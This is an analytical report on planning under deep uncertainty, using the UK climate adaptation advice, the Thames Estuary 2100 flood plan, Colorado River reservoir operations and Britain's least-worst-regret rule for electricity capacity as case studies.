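According to the Climate Change Committee, the world will reach about 2°C of warming in the 2050s if governments keep to their current policies and the climate responds to emissions at the median rate. The Committee calls this the minimum to prepare for because worse outcomes are possible. A stronger climate response could bring about 2.5°C by the 2050s and 3.5°C by 2100, and 2°C could arrive as early as the 2030s. Warming above 4°C by 2100 would take both a strong response and emissions at the upper end of what current policies imply. Because 2°C is the median projection, an organisation that prepares only for that much warming has roughly an even chance of facing a hotter climate.

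The median applies to warming, though, not to weather. The Committee wants water supplies to withstand a 1-in-500-year drought by 2040. Its heatwave for a 2°C climate reaches 43°C, a figure chosen to be about as likely as the record 40°C heat of 2022. The equivalent for 4°C is 48°C. A plan for 2°C therefore covers very bad years at that level of warming, but it doesn't cover greater warming.

The 2°C floor looks low under the quantile rule. Suppose an extra layer of flood protection saves five times its cost if warming is high enough to need it, and is wasted otherwise. The planner gains four times the cost or loses the cost, so under the rule they should build for the 80th percentile of warming. *A Well-Adapted UK* puts the benefits of flood and coastal defence at about five times the cost, although that is an average and the last layer of a wall would return less. A lower floor makes sense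 if builders can add the extra layer later. The Committee takes this approach to 4°C, recommending that new settlements and long-lived infrastructure should have "flexible designs that can be upgraded if required over time".

### What "consider" costs

The Climate Change Committee estimates that adaptation needs about £11 billion of investment a year until the 2050s, with a range of £7–22 billion, split about evenly between public and private money. Its *British way of life under threat from heat, flooding and drought* estimates that, without adaptation, 2°C of warming would cause damage worth 1–5% of GDP by 2050, or £60–260 billion a year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the £11 billion pays for selected measures in only seven of the fourteen systems the Committee studied, leaving out energy and food security among others, and those measures would not prevent all of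 the damage. But the Committee expects them to return tens of billions of pounds, so the case for spending doesn't depend on the exact ratio of damage to investment.

The £11 billion in the Climate Change Committee's *Well-Adapted UK Adaptation investment analysis* (2026) covers only the extra investment needed under 2°C by 2050, and none of it is for 4°C. The £22 billion figure assumes the same warming but less favourable conditions, such as larger cost overruns. The analysis also omits systemic and catastrophic risks, because there is little clear evidence on what would reduce them. These may be a large part of the problem. The Committee cites an estimate that catastrophic risks and others missing from the usual figures could cost about 3% of GDP in 2041–2060 if the world does little to cut emissions.

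The advice to consider 4°C therefore has no budget, though it could affect design. The Committee wants infrastructure standards and planning rules for new buildings to take account of 4°C. If ministers wrote this into the rules, builders would have to pay something for flexibility. A commentary from the London School of Economics describes the advice more strongly, as a call to prepare for a plausible 4°C world.

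In July 2026 the government accepted the first half of the advice, to prepare for 2°C. Defra's post *Building a more resilient UK* (2026) commits the whole of government to planning for at least 2°C by 2050, with measurable objectives to follow in 2028. It does not mention 4°C. The government announced up to £30 million of new money for evidence, with £13 million going to the Met Office for climate projections and £17 million to a centre that will study which measures work. Another £3 million supports regional authorities. For comparison, £11 billion a year is about £30 million a day. Baroness Brown, the Climate Change Committee's adaptation chair, welcomed the planning assumption in the committee's *Response to the government's new climate adaptation package* and asked for "significantly more funding".

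The lack of money is easiest to see in planning for heat. *A Well-Adapted UK* estimates that heat kills 1,400–3,000 people a year now and will kill 3,000–10,000 a year by 2050 without further adaptation. Brown, citing the Met Office, said that more than 2,700 people were thought to have died in England and Wales in the heatwaves of May and June 2026. Visits to vulnerable people, public cool spaces, changes to working practices and cooling in hospitals could together prevent around 40% of the deaths projected for 2050. Many of these measures take little time to introduce, and they are worth having at either 2°C or 4°C of warming.

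The first misallocation is therefore too little spending on the central case, judged by the government's own planning assumption. Its size is uncertain because the Committee found few robust estimates of what Britain already spends on adaptation. For floods, it says keeping risk near today's level would cost £1.6–2.2 billion a year, significantly more than current investment.

### Option value and the barrier

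Flexible designs are worth paying for because they let a planner postpone an expensive choice until more is known. The amount that the planner can expect to save this way is the option value. Suppose a town can build a full sea barrier now for 100. Or it can spend 58 on a small wall with strong foundations, and another 40 to raise it if seas rise fast, which has a 20% chance. The wall's expected cost is

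58 + 0.2 × 40 = 66.

The strong foundations make this possible. If the same wall cost 50 on ordinary foundations, and the town had to build the full barrier when seas rose fast, the expected cost would be 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 70. Strong foundations add 8 to the price and save an average of 12 later.

As long as the town gets enough warning, the strong wall costs 58 if seas rise slowly and 98 if they rise fast. Both are less than 100, so every decision rule would choose it over the barrier. But suppose a quarter of the fast cases, or 5% of all cases, arrive before the town can raise the wall, and cause damage D. The town now pays for the raising in only 15% of cases, and the expected cost becomes

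58 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.05D = 64 + 0.05D.

The full barrier is cheaper on average once D exceeds 720. A town that follows minimax regret would switch to it at D = 84, and one that follows minimax would switch at D = 42. The rules give the same result when warning is certain but widely different results otherwise.

Warnings must be more reliable when the potential damage is greater. If D is 2,000, the full barrier has the lower expected cost once more than about 9% of fast cases come without warning. Staged planning therefore depends on warnings arriving early enough to plan, pay for and finish the work.

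### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has the best-known staged plan. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates near Woolwich, has protected the capital since 1982. The German development agency GIZ (2024) notes that the barrier's designers planned for a useful life of 60 years, based on early-1970s assumptions about climate change. A major change to the Thames defences takes 20 to 30 years, so work on a new plan began in 2003. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it in 2012. Its ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), counts 1.42 million people and £321 billion of homes behind the defences.

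The plan uses adaptation pathways, which are alternative sequences of measures with a procedure for switching between them. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* describes how the planners built them. For each cause of change, such as a warming climate, they chose indicators, such as the sea level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary. They set a threshold for each indicator, chose measures that would keep the risk acceptable once the threshold was reached, and estimated how long each measure would take to plan and build. The deadline for deciding on a measure is the date the threshold is expected to be reached, minus this lead time.

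For the ten-year review, the Environment Agency used the highest scenario in the official 2018 projections, rather than a median, as its main sea-level scenario, because its guidance calls for more caution where a flood could be extreme. In that scenario, the sea rises 1.15 metres at Southend between 1990 and 2100. According to the London Climate Change Partnership (2021), the pathways can also cope with a rise of more than four metres, and all of them lead to an upgraded or replacement barrier. This approach is close to robust satisficing, with a high sea-level rise as its central case.

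Walls on the two sides of the barrier have different triggers for being raised. Downstream, the walls face the full storm tide. The London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives their trigger as the point when a storm tide with a 0.1% annual chance exceeds 5.24 metres above the national reference level at Southend. The first stage adds 0.3 or 0.6 metres, depending on the place. Upstream, the trigger is how often the barrier has to close. As the sea rises, the gates must shut more often to stop high tides overtopping the upstream walls, and frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance. The Environment Agency set the limit at an average of 50 closures a year. Higher upstream walls let more tides through safely, which reduces closures and keeps the barrier reliable.

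There are four options for the barrier: improving the present one, combining the present one with flood storage, building a new one, or building one with locks for ships. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and *Taking an adaptive approach* give the current dates, which the table compares with the original ones.

| Measure | Deadline in 2012 plan | Deadline in 2023 plan |
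|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose an option for the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have that option in place | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2100 |

The planners have mostly added preparation time. They now allow 30 years between choosing a barrier and finishing it, up from 20 in the original plan, and 10 to 15 years to plan the downstream work, up from five. A longer lead time makes a given warning less useful, so they have to decide sooner even though the sea-level threshold has not changed.

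### Do planners act on the triggers?

The Environment Agency brought the upstream work forward by 15 years before the trigger, the number of barrier closures, had moved. It found no statistically significant increase in closures by 2020. Only three years had seen more than ten, although one of them, 2013–14, had 50. The agency chose an earlier date because the sea-level projection and the estimate of present spring tides had both risen. Planners have to act on forecasts because the work has such a long lead time that it would be far too late to start once average closures reached 50.

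The plan therefore depends on its forecasts, and measurements will be slow to correct them. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) reported that the sea rose about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly more than the plan projected. The 2021 review found a rise of 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. To reach 1.15 metres by 2100, the sea would have to rise by an average of nearly 13 millimetres a year after 2018. Most of the rise in that scenario is still to come, so tide gauge readings may not help much for years in distinguishing it from a milder or more extreme one. The Environment Agency warns that changes in the Antarctic ice sheet could alter the rate significantly, and if that happened quickly, London could be warned too late to prepare.

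Acting on a trigger also depends on the defences' owners and on funding. The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39% by length. In London, an Act of 1879 lets it repair a neglected defence and charge the owner, but outside the area the Act covers it has no express power to make owners do repairs. The share of defences in the required condition fell from 98.6% to 97.5% in the five years before the 2021 review, just below the 98% target. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding* puts the cost of the whole plan at £16 billion. The homes behind the defences are worth about twenty times that. One flood would destroy only part of their value, but the ratio suggests that London can tolerate little delay in warnings. The first big deadline for raising walls is 2040, so the evidence so far covers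 revising dates and maintaining defences, but not that more expensive work.

### Flexibility as an excuse for delay

A flexible plan can become an excuse for delay. Each review gives a government a chance to put off an expensive measure, and the ministers who save the money are unlikely to be in office when the flood comes. The Thames record is some evidence against this. The 2021 review found that the new water-level data, taken alone, might have justified a later date for the downstream walls, yet the 2023 plan kept 2040. Every date in the table has stayed the same or moved earlier. The reviews have run slightly late. The Environment Agency had promised the updated plan for 2022 but published it in April 2023, and its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) shows that a summary of the fifteen-year review, planned for 2025, appeared in August 2026.

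The objection has more force nationally. The Climate Change Committee told Hardy that governments had "repeatedly failed" in their ambitions to make Britain resilient. In *The Climate Change Committee analysis is clear*, an Institute for Government comment, Hodgkin and Rutter saw no guarantee that a "cash-strapped government" would follow through on the 2026 report. Anna Stevens, a reader commenting under Defra's announcement, complained that an emergency cannot wait for more research.

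Research can still be worth funding, however. In the barrier example with damage of 2,000, better monitoring that cut the unannounced cases from 5% to 1% would lower the wall's expected cost from 164 to about 86. That is 14 less than the full barrier, so the town could reasonably pay up to 14 for the monitoring. By the same reasoning, the Met Office's £13 million could be worth a great deal, but only to someone who has already bought an option that the warning would let them use. A town that builds on ordinary foundations has no such option, so it has only postponed the cost, even if it calls its plan adaptive.

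Planners on the Thames have chosen indicators, set thresholds and fixed a date for deciding on the barrier, so anyone can see if they miss it. The national advice on 4°C does not yet have indicators, thresholds or a decision date, and without a budget it is not yet a hedge against that much warming. The flexible designs would become a hedge if the government required them in the standards for what Britain is building now, because strong foundations are much cheaper to lay before a wall is built than after.

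## The Colorado River: operating reservoirs on the most probable inflow

The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the Colorado River's largest dams, forecasts how much water will reach them. It defines its central case as the median forecast and plans each year's operations around it, under rules adopted in 2007. Since then, the river's two main reservoirs have fallen to record lows. In January 2026 the Bureau stopped using probabilities in its long-term planning, but it still uses the median to plan each year's operations.

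### The river and its two reservoirs

The Colorado supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven American states and Mexico. An acre-foot of water, enough to cover an acre one foot deep, is about 1,230 cubic metres. The Colorado River Compact of 1922 granted the upper and lower halves of the basin 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year each. According to The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River’s next 10 years*, the negotiators assumed an average flow of 18 maf.

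The river has carried much less. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) puts the average natural flow, which is what the river would carry without dams and diversions, at 14.6 million acre-feet (maf) a year for 1906–2024 and 12.4 maf for 2000–2024. These figures imply an average of about 15.2 maf before 2000. Even then, the two grants would have taken almost all of the average flow, leaving little for Mexico.

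Lake Powell and Lake Mead carry water over from wet years to dry ones. Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam on the Utah-Arizona border, collects water from the upper basin and releases it towards Mead. Mead, behind Hoover Dam, supplies Arizona, California, Nevada and Mexico. If Powell's surface drops below 3,490 feet above sea level, Glen Canyon Dam can no longer generate power, and water can leave only through lower outlets. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) warns that depending on those outlets for long could make the dam less reliable and threaten supplies downstream. Hoover Dam stops generating power when Mead falls to 950 feet. Near 895 feet, a level called dead pool, very little water can get past the dam.

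A ten-foot drop does little harm when the lakes are high but a great deal near these thresholds, so most of the expected loss comes from long runs of dry years. The consequences of forecast errors are also uneven, because the Bureau can release excess water from Powell to Mead later but cannot send water back upstream.

### The 24-Month Study

Storage in the river's reservoirs fell from 55.8 million acre-feet (maf) in October 1999 to 32.1 maf in September 2007, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* (2007). The Department of the Interior, which oversees the Bureau, responded in 2007 with guidelines that tied releases from Lake Powell and cuts in deliveries from Lake Mead to the lakes' water levels.

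The guidelines rely on projected reservoir levels. Every month the Bureau publishes a 24-Month Study, which simulates the reservoirs two years ahead, and the August edition largely determines the following year's operations. The study's "most probable" run uses the median inflow, according to the Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). A second run, the "minimum probable", uses a much lower inflow that the Bureau gives a 10% chance, the Arizona Daily Star reports.

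The plan for 2026, for example, was based on the August 2025 study. That study projected that Mead would start the year between 1,050 and 1,075 feet, which placed the lower basin in shortage, according to the California Water Library. It also put Powell's release for the year at 7.48 maf, according to the Colorado Department of Natural Resources.

A 2024 revision of the guidelines left this August procedure in place, and the Bureau of Reclamation's *March 2026 Most Probable 24-Month Study* (2026) cites both the guidelines and the revision as its basis. The revision mainly added safeguards. It called for at least 3 maf of water savings by the end of 2026, according to an Interior announcement reposted by Certrec, and it allowed Powell's release to go below 7.48 maf.

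The Bureau needed that flexibility almost at once. The winter of 2025–26 had the lowest snowpack since records began in the 1930s. By May, *Water Supply and Operations Reports* (2026) put the forecast inflow to Powell for April to July at 13% of normal, the lowest on record. The April study's most probable run had Powell ending the year at 3,471 feet, 19 feet below the level at which power generation stops. The median forecast was therefore enough to show the danger, without the minimum probable run.

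Interior cut the year's release from Powell to 6.0 maf and approved the transfer of up to 1 maf from Flaming Gorge, an upstream reservoir. With the lower release included, the Bureau of Reclamation's *July 2026 Probable Minimum 24-Month Study* (2026) projected that Powell would end the year at about 3,504 feet even in the dry case. The hedge had protected Glen Canyon Dam for the time being, but it only moved water between reservoirs. The water kept in Powell did not reach Mead, and the upper states want Flaming Gorge refilled in better years.

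### Forecast errors and falling lakes

One year of very low inflow does not prove that the forecasts were biased, because a sound median forecast is too high half the time. Measuring bias would require counting how often inflow fell below the median forecast over many years. The Bureau of Reclamation has criticized its own forecasts over longer horizons. To test the 2007 guidelines, it sampled future flows from the record for 1906–2005. Almost all of those years come from the period when the river averaged about 15.2 million acre-feet, and the average since 2000 has been nearly a fifth lower. In seven of the 18 years from 2008 to 2025, the flow was less than 75% of the 1991–2020 average, according to the Bureau's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026).

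The century of records was a defensible starting point in 2007. The eight years to 2007 were the driest eight-year period on record, but experts could still reasonably treat them as one bad drought among many. That became harder to defend as the dry years continued. Powell's releases still averaged 8.5 maf a year from 2008 to 2026, slightly above Interior's long-standing objective of at least 8.23 maf, while the lakes kept falling. States and federal agencies negotiated extra drought measures in 2014, 2019 and 2024, and Interior has taken extraordinary steps to protect Glen Canyon Dam since 2021. Interior has needed emergency measures so often that it must have misjudged its central case. By this report's test, it misallocated water more than money, because the releases suited a wetter river than the one Interior was by then describing in its drought plans.

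### Planning without probabilities

Most of the 2007 guidelines were due to expire in 2026. Federal law requires an agency to compare the environmental effects of its options before a decision of this size, and in January the Bureau of Reclamation published a draft of that comparison, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). In the draft, the Bureau concluded that its earlier probabilistic projections "did not convey the actual risks facing the system" and had contributed to insufficient protection against drought. The Bureau had funded research on prediction since 2004 with only limited improvement, so it treated the river's long-term flow as deeply uncertain, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities.

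The replacement grew out of robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research institute. Analysts start with candidate plans instead of a forecast, identify the futures in which each plan fails, and then improve the plan. RAND introduced the method into the Bureau's long-term planning in a 2012 study of the basin.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes the 2026 version, which begins with 400 sequences of annual river flow. Some repeat the dry years since 1988, some come from climate models, and some reshuffle a reconstructed sixteenth-century drought. The Bureau took 200 sequences from three complete sets and used an algorithm to pick 200 more from two larger sets, each time choosing the sequence least like those it already had. Combining the 400 sequences with three possible starting levels for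 the lakes gave 1,200 futures.

The next step is to score each plan's robustness, which is the share of futures in which it meets a goal. A goal has four parts: a quantity, a threshold, a direction and a frequency. For example, Powell's monthly level must stay above 3,500 feet in 100% of months. If s is 1 for each future in which the plan meets the goal and 0 for each in which it fails, the score over N futures is

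R = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N.

The Bureau then looks for each plan's vulnerability, the conditions in which it tends to fail. An algorithm tests 15 measures of river flow, such as the average over the driest ten years. For each measure that describes dry conditions, the algorithm finds a cut-off above which about 90% of futures meet the goal. The analysts keep the measure that best predicts failure on the other side of the cut-off. They use one measure at a time because this makes the results easier to understand.

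The Bureau also put a version of the method online. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and built 356 operating strategies. The tool helped shape two of the alternatives in the draft.

### How the alternatives performed

The draft compared a legally required "no action" option with four alternatives. Basic Coordination needs no new agreements among water users. Enhanced Coordination draws on ideas from Native American tribes and federal agencies, and spreads storage between the two lakes. Maximum Operational Flexibility comes from conservation groups and responds to total storage and recent flows. Supply Driven sets Powell's release at 65% of the average natural flow over the previous three years. The Bureau tested Supply Driven both with cuts shared by legal priority, under which holders of newer rights lose water first, and with cuts shared proportionally.

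The table gives the largest yearly cut in lower-basin deliveries under each alternative, including assumed cuts to Mexico. It also gives the robustness scores and the 20-year average flow at or below which each lake becomes vulnerable.

| Alternative | Largest cut (maf) | Powell always above 3,500 ft (% of futures) | Mead always above 975 ft (% of futures) | Powell vulnerable at (maf a year) | Mead vulnerable at (maf a year) |
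|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 20 | 25 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 25 | 58 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 82 | 75 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 87 | 79 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Supply Driven, by priority | 2.1 | 24 | 71 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| Supply Driven, in proportion | 2.1 | 24 | 80 | 13.9 | 10.5 |

The river's 20-year average in 2025 was 12.7 maf, so Powell would probably drop below 3,500 feet under Basic Coordination or Supply Driven even if the river got no drier. The near-term outlook is similar. If the lakes start low in 2027, those two alternatives leave Powell vulnerable at a five-year average of 11.3 maf or less, and the latest five-year average was 11.1 maf. Enhanced Coordination lowers that threshold to 8.6 maf, well below any five-year average on record.

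A plan is safe above its cut-off but does not always fail below it. No Action protected Powell in a fifth of the futures, even though its cut-off of 18.6 maf is higher than every 20-year average since 1906.

Maximum Operational Flexibility also protects the lakes by cutting deliveries by as much as 4.0 maf, which its high scores don't account for. The three lower states' normal allocation is 7.5 maf. If the Bureau had scored the alternatives on a different goal, such as never cutting deliveries by more than 1.5 maf, Basic Coordination would have done much better and Maximum Operational Flexibility much worse. The Bureau reports average cuts separately, so readers can see the trade-off, but the method doesn't determine how many farms should lose water to make a reservoir safer.

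The Bureau calls a future critically dry if the river averages less than 10 maf a year from 2027 to 2046. In those futures, Mead would be below 975 feet in more than half of all months even under Enhanced Coordination and Maximum Operational Flexibility, the two alternatives with the largest cuts. Under Basic Coordination and Supply Driven, critically low levels at Powell would restrict releases in more than 60% of months.

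### Does counting futures assume equal probabilities?

One objection is that a robustness score is itself a probability. The formula for R gives every future a weight of 1/N, so the score equals the chance of success for someone who thinks all the futures are equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad's doubt about robust satisficing applies in practice here because the scores depend on which futures the analysts include.

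The Bureau did not choose its 400 flow sequences to represent likelihood, and it picked half of them partly for being unusual, which gives rare patterns more weight than a forecaster would. But before sampling, it also removed 996 very wet sequences from one set of 5,600, because it thought their high flows dubious and did not want them to make the whole collection wetter. Removing them may well have been right, but it required a judgement about which futures are plausible, which is the kind of judgement a probability expresses. The draft's summary table even presents the scores as likelihoods, with a higher percentage meaning a better chance that Powell will stay high enough to generate power.

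The Bureau replies that the scores are for ranking alternatives and do not estimate the chance of success. This works when one plan succeeds in almost every future where another does. Maximum Operational Flexibility protects Powell at much lower flows than Basic Coordination, over both five and 20 years, so it would rank higher on that goal under almost any reasonable weighting of the futures.

The reply is weaker when two plans score almost the same. On protecting Mead, Supply Driven with proportional cuts scores 80% and Maximum Operational Flexibility 79%. Supply Driven withstands lower flows over the first five years (8.7 maf against 9.1), but Maximum Operational Flexibility does over 20 years (10.2 against 10.5). Adding short, early droughts to the collection would favour Supply Driven and adding long ones would favour Maximum Operational Flexibility, so a one-point lead gives the Bureau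 little basis for choosing between them.

The vulnerability analysis offers a better reply. The Bureau found that under Supply Driven, Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the river averages less than 11.9 maf over ten years. The river averaged 11.8 maf from 2012 to 2021. A reader can use that comparison without deciding what share of all possible futures contains such a drought. The cut-off still depends somewhat on the sample, because the algorithm sets it by counting futures. The reader also has to judge whether a drought like the last one could return, but that judgement is now explicit and much easier to make than a forecast of the river's flow to 2060.

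### The August 2026 decision

The draft named no preferred alternative because Interior hoped the seven states would agree on one, but they did not. The final environmental impact statement, which the Bureau of Reclamation published in July 2026 under the same title as the draft, proposed a ten-year framework. It allows yearly releases from Powell of 5.0 to 12.0 maf and cuts of up to 3.0 maf to the three lower states. Detailed rules would follow every two years. The Bureau kept the draft's method but used 400 futures and looked only at 2027–2036, so the new scores can't be compared with the draft's.

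Interior Secretary Doug Burgum adopted the framework on 21 August, together with guidelines for 2027 and 2028. KSL's *Feds establish goal for Lake Powell elevations with finalized 2-year plan* reported that Powell had reached its lowest level on record earlier that month. Mead had also just set a record low, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). Together the two lakes held 12.5 maf, the least since Powell began to fill in 1963.

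The guidelines cut deliveries to the lower states by 1.25 maf a year: 760,000 acre-feet from Arizona, 440,000 from California and 50,000 from Nevada. Water users are to save another 700,000 acre-feet in total over 2026–2028. The yearly cut is slightly less than the about 1.3 maf lost each year to evaporation and other causes at and below Mead. It is also much smaller than the cuts that gave the best protection in the draft, although the framework allows larger ones.

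The Bureau still bases its operation of Powell on the median. It uses the most probable run to decide which set of rules applies, and adjusts releases each month to keep the projected level at or above 3,510 feet. There is a reasonable case for using probabilities here and not in the long-term analysis, because by spring forecasters have useful information about the coming months from the snow on the mountains, and they have nothing comparable for the 2040s.

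Under the guidelines, if the August study shows that a release of 7.0 maf would take Powell below 3,510 feet, the Bureau puts off the decision on the release until April, when it knows much more about the snowpack. Over the winter it sets monthly releases with the 3,510-foot target in mind. This rule applies in 2027. Western Water's *Lake Powell faces low-elevation operations in 2027* (2026) reports that the August study projected such a fall, so the Bureau published one run with a release of 6 maf and another with 7 maf.

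The weakness of a 3,510-foot target is that it leaves the same 20-foot buffer above 3,490 feet, the level at which power generation stops, however uncertain the forecast is. Suppose the median projection is exactly 3,510 feet, errors follow a normal distribution, and the Bureau makes no further adjustments. The chance of falling below 3,490 feet is about 9% if the standard deviation is 15 feet, and about 25% if it is 30 feet. A target based on a low percentile of inflow would widen the buffer as uncertainty grew. If the loss from overestimating inflow is nine times the loss from underestimating it by the same amount, the quantile rule gives the 10th percentile. The Bureau already produces a run close to that for each minimum probable study.

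If the projection drops below 3,500 feet despite these adjustments, Interior must consult the states, tribes and others on what to do next. This trigger therefore starts a negotiation among states that have already failed to agree for more than three years, whereas the triggers on the Thames lead to particular measures. Interior can still act alone by reducing Powell's release further, to as little as 5.0 maf under the framework. That would protect Glen Canyon Dam but lower Lake Mead, and only deeper cuts in water use would protect both.

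## Electricity supply: Britain's least-worst-regret rule and the Texas blackout

Like the Bureau of Reclamation in its long-term analysis, British electricity planners avoid probabilities when they decide how much generating capacity the country needs. They use minimax regret, also called least worst regret. The government buys most of the capacity at an auction about four years before the winter it is needed and tops it up a year before. It pays the winning companies to have power stations, batteries or other supplies ready when the system is short of electricity. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which took over the job from National Grid, recommends how much to buy, and a minister decides.

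National Grid's models gave a different amount for every scenario, so it needed a way to choose one. The Panel of Technical Experts, a group of specialists appointed by the government, suggested least worst regret in *EMR Panel's Final Report on National Grid's ECR*. Planners in many other sectors already used this rule.

### The 2015 calculation

Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, reworked National Grid's 2015 recommendation, which was for the winter of 2019–20. National Grid considered 19 cases: five main scenarios and 14 variations on them, such as a cold winter. In case i, the yearly cost in pounds of having x megawatts (MW) of capacity is

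cost = 17,000 × Uᵢ(x) + 49,000 × x,

where Uᵢ(x) is the number of megawatt-hours that customers should expect to want and not get. National Grid valued each of those at £17,000 and put the cost of one more megawatt at £49,000 a year. Another megawatt saves £17,000 for every hour in which supply falls short, so it is worth buying if the planner expects more than 49,000/17,000 = 2.88 such hours a year. The government's reliability standard is three hours.

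Two of the 19 cases determined the answer. One combined slow economic and environmental progress with low demand, and the other was a cold winter in a scenario called Consumer Power. As the government buys more capacity, its regret over the expense rises in the first case and its regret over shortages falls in the second. The worst regret is smallest where the two are equal, which Zachary puts at 47.8 gigawatts (GW). National Grid recommended 47.9 GW because it considered only amounts that exactly met the reliability standard in one of its cases.

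We can roughly reconstruct the regrets from two further figures. Zachary found that 47.8 GW would also have the lowest expected cost if the low-demand case had a 68% chance and the cold winter 32%. The Panel of Technical Experts (2016) cites work at Imperial College in which cutting peak demand by 1.5 GW reduces the expected shortfall from three hours a year to one. If extra capacity reduces the risk exponentially, and at the same rate in both cases, 47.8 GW leaves an expected shortfall of about 0.7 hours with low demand and 7.5 hours in the cold winter. The regrets are then roughly as follows.

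| Capacity (GW) | Regret with low demand (£m a year) | Regret in a cold winter (£m a year) | Worst regret (£m a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.8 | 12 | 182 | 182 |
| 47.8 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 48.8 | 83 | 2 | 83 |

On these figures, the best amount of capacity would be about 45.9 GW for the low-demand case and 49.1 GW for the cold winter. The rule gives an amount closer to the second because the cost of shortages rises faster than the cost of spare plant.

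Minimizing expected cost would have led to buying almost the same amount of capacity. Zachary gave all 19 cases equal probability and got 48.0 GW. Equal weights on the five main scenarios gave 47.7 GW. Leaving out the scenario written by the government's energy department raised these figures to 48.1 and 48.0 GW respectively. The choice of rule mattered less than the cost assumptions. According to CMS's *Capacity Market Auction 2015 results*, 46.35 GW sold at auction for £18,000 per megawatt a year, well below the assumed £49,000. At that price, the reconstruction would justify about 1.4 GW more capacity than National Grid recommended.

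### Who draws up the list

The two rules agreed in 2015 partly because the 19 cases were spread fairly evenly between the extremes. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners cannot count on such agreement. They prove that when the decision is a single quantity and each case has a bowl-shaped cost curve, no more than two cases determine the least-worst-regret answer. With n quantities to choose, the limit is n + 1. In 2015 National Grid could have deleted the other 17 cases without changing that answer. The two that mattered were both variations, which had probably received less attention than the main scenarios.

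The rule therefore requires judgement about which extreme cases to include, rather than how probable each one is. The Panel of Technical Experts tested the effect of this choice on the next recommendation, 49.5 GW for the winter of 2020–21. National Grid had included cases in which up to 2.3 GW of contracted power stations failed to deliver. The recommendation fell to 48.1 GW when the panel removed those cases, and also when it kept them but gave the worst one a weight of 15% and scaled the milder ones down further. At National Grid's assumed cost, the 1.4 GW difference comes to about £69 million a year.

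Least worst regret is not quite equivalent to treating every case as equally probable, which is how the panel explained it. In the 2015 reconstruction, a planner who thought the two deciding cases equally likely would buy about 48.3 GW, half a gigawatt more than under the rule. Anderson and Zachary also construct a choice among three options in which the rule leads to one that no set of probabilities could justify.

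Changing the list of options can also reverse the ranking, and this matters most when planners choose among separate projects. National Grid used least worst regret every year to decide which transmission network improvements to start. In an example from Anderson and Zachary, planners can build any combination of projects X, Y and Z. The table gives the regrets for two combinations, with and without Z on the list.

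| Options and choice | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z available, build Y only | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z available, build X and Y | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Z withdrawn, build Y only | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z withdrawn, build X and Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With Z available, the rule chooses Y alone, and every other combination has a worst regret of at least 3. When Z drops out, the rule chooses X and Y together, although neither project's costs have changed and the planners were never going to build Z. The choice changes because Y with Z is the cheapest combination in scenario C, and without that comparison, building X and Y looks much better.

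The owner of X would gain a contract if Z's owner withdrew. Anderson and Zachary show that adding an option can also change the result. If an option is the cheapest in even one scenario, someone can make it win by adding another option with suitably chosen costs. The result can also depend on which scenarios are included. In a second example, with three projects and five scenarios, the rule selects building nothing, but deleting any one scenario changes the selection, and each deletion gives a different result.

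Anderson and Zachary prove that, under fairly general conditions, a rule based on regret can avoid these reversals only if it amounts to minimising expected cost with some set of probabilities. Whoever draws up the list should therefore have to defend the extreme cases in public, and preferably should not gain from the result. NESO does have a stake in the result. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) points out that NESO would take some of the blame for a blackout but pays nothing for surplus capacity, although the panel has seen no evidence that NESO has substantially exploited this.

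### The case for avoiding probabilities

The Panel of Technical Experts (2017) summarises three objections that Wilson and Zachary, National Grid's academic advisers, raised to giving every case a probability. It would take far more work, because planners would also have to estimate which events tend to occur together. Outsiders would find the analysis harder to follow. And the probabilities would still be subjective, so the analysis would still depend on guesswork.

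Anderson and Zachary add that particular companies gain or lose money from these decisions, so a fixed procedure protects officials from suspicions of favouritism. Some scenarios also depend on politics. For example, electricity demand will be higher if homes switch to heat pumps than if they burn hydrogen, and that depends partly on ministers. Zachary thinks it may be inappropriate for planners to second-guess such decisions. Using regret also has an advantage over plain minimax, in which a single disastrous scenario can determine the choice even when every option does almost equally badly in it.

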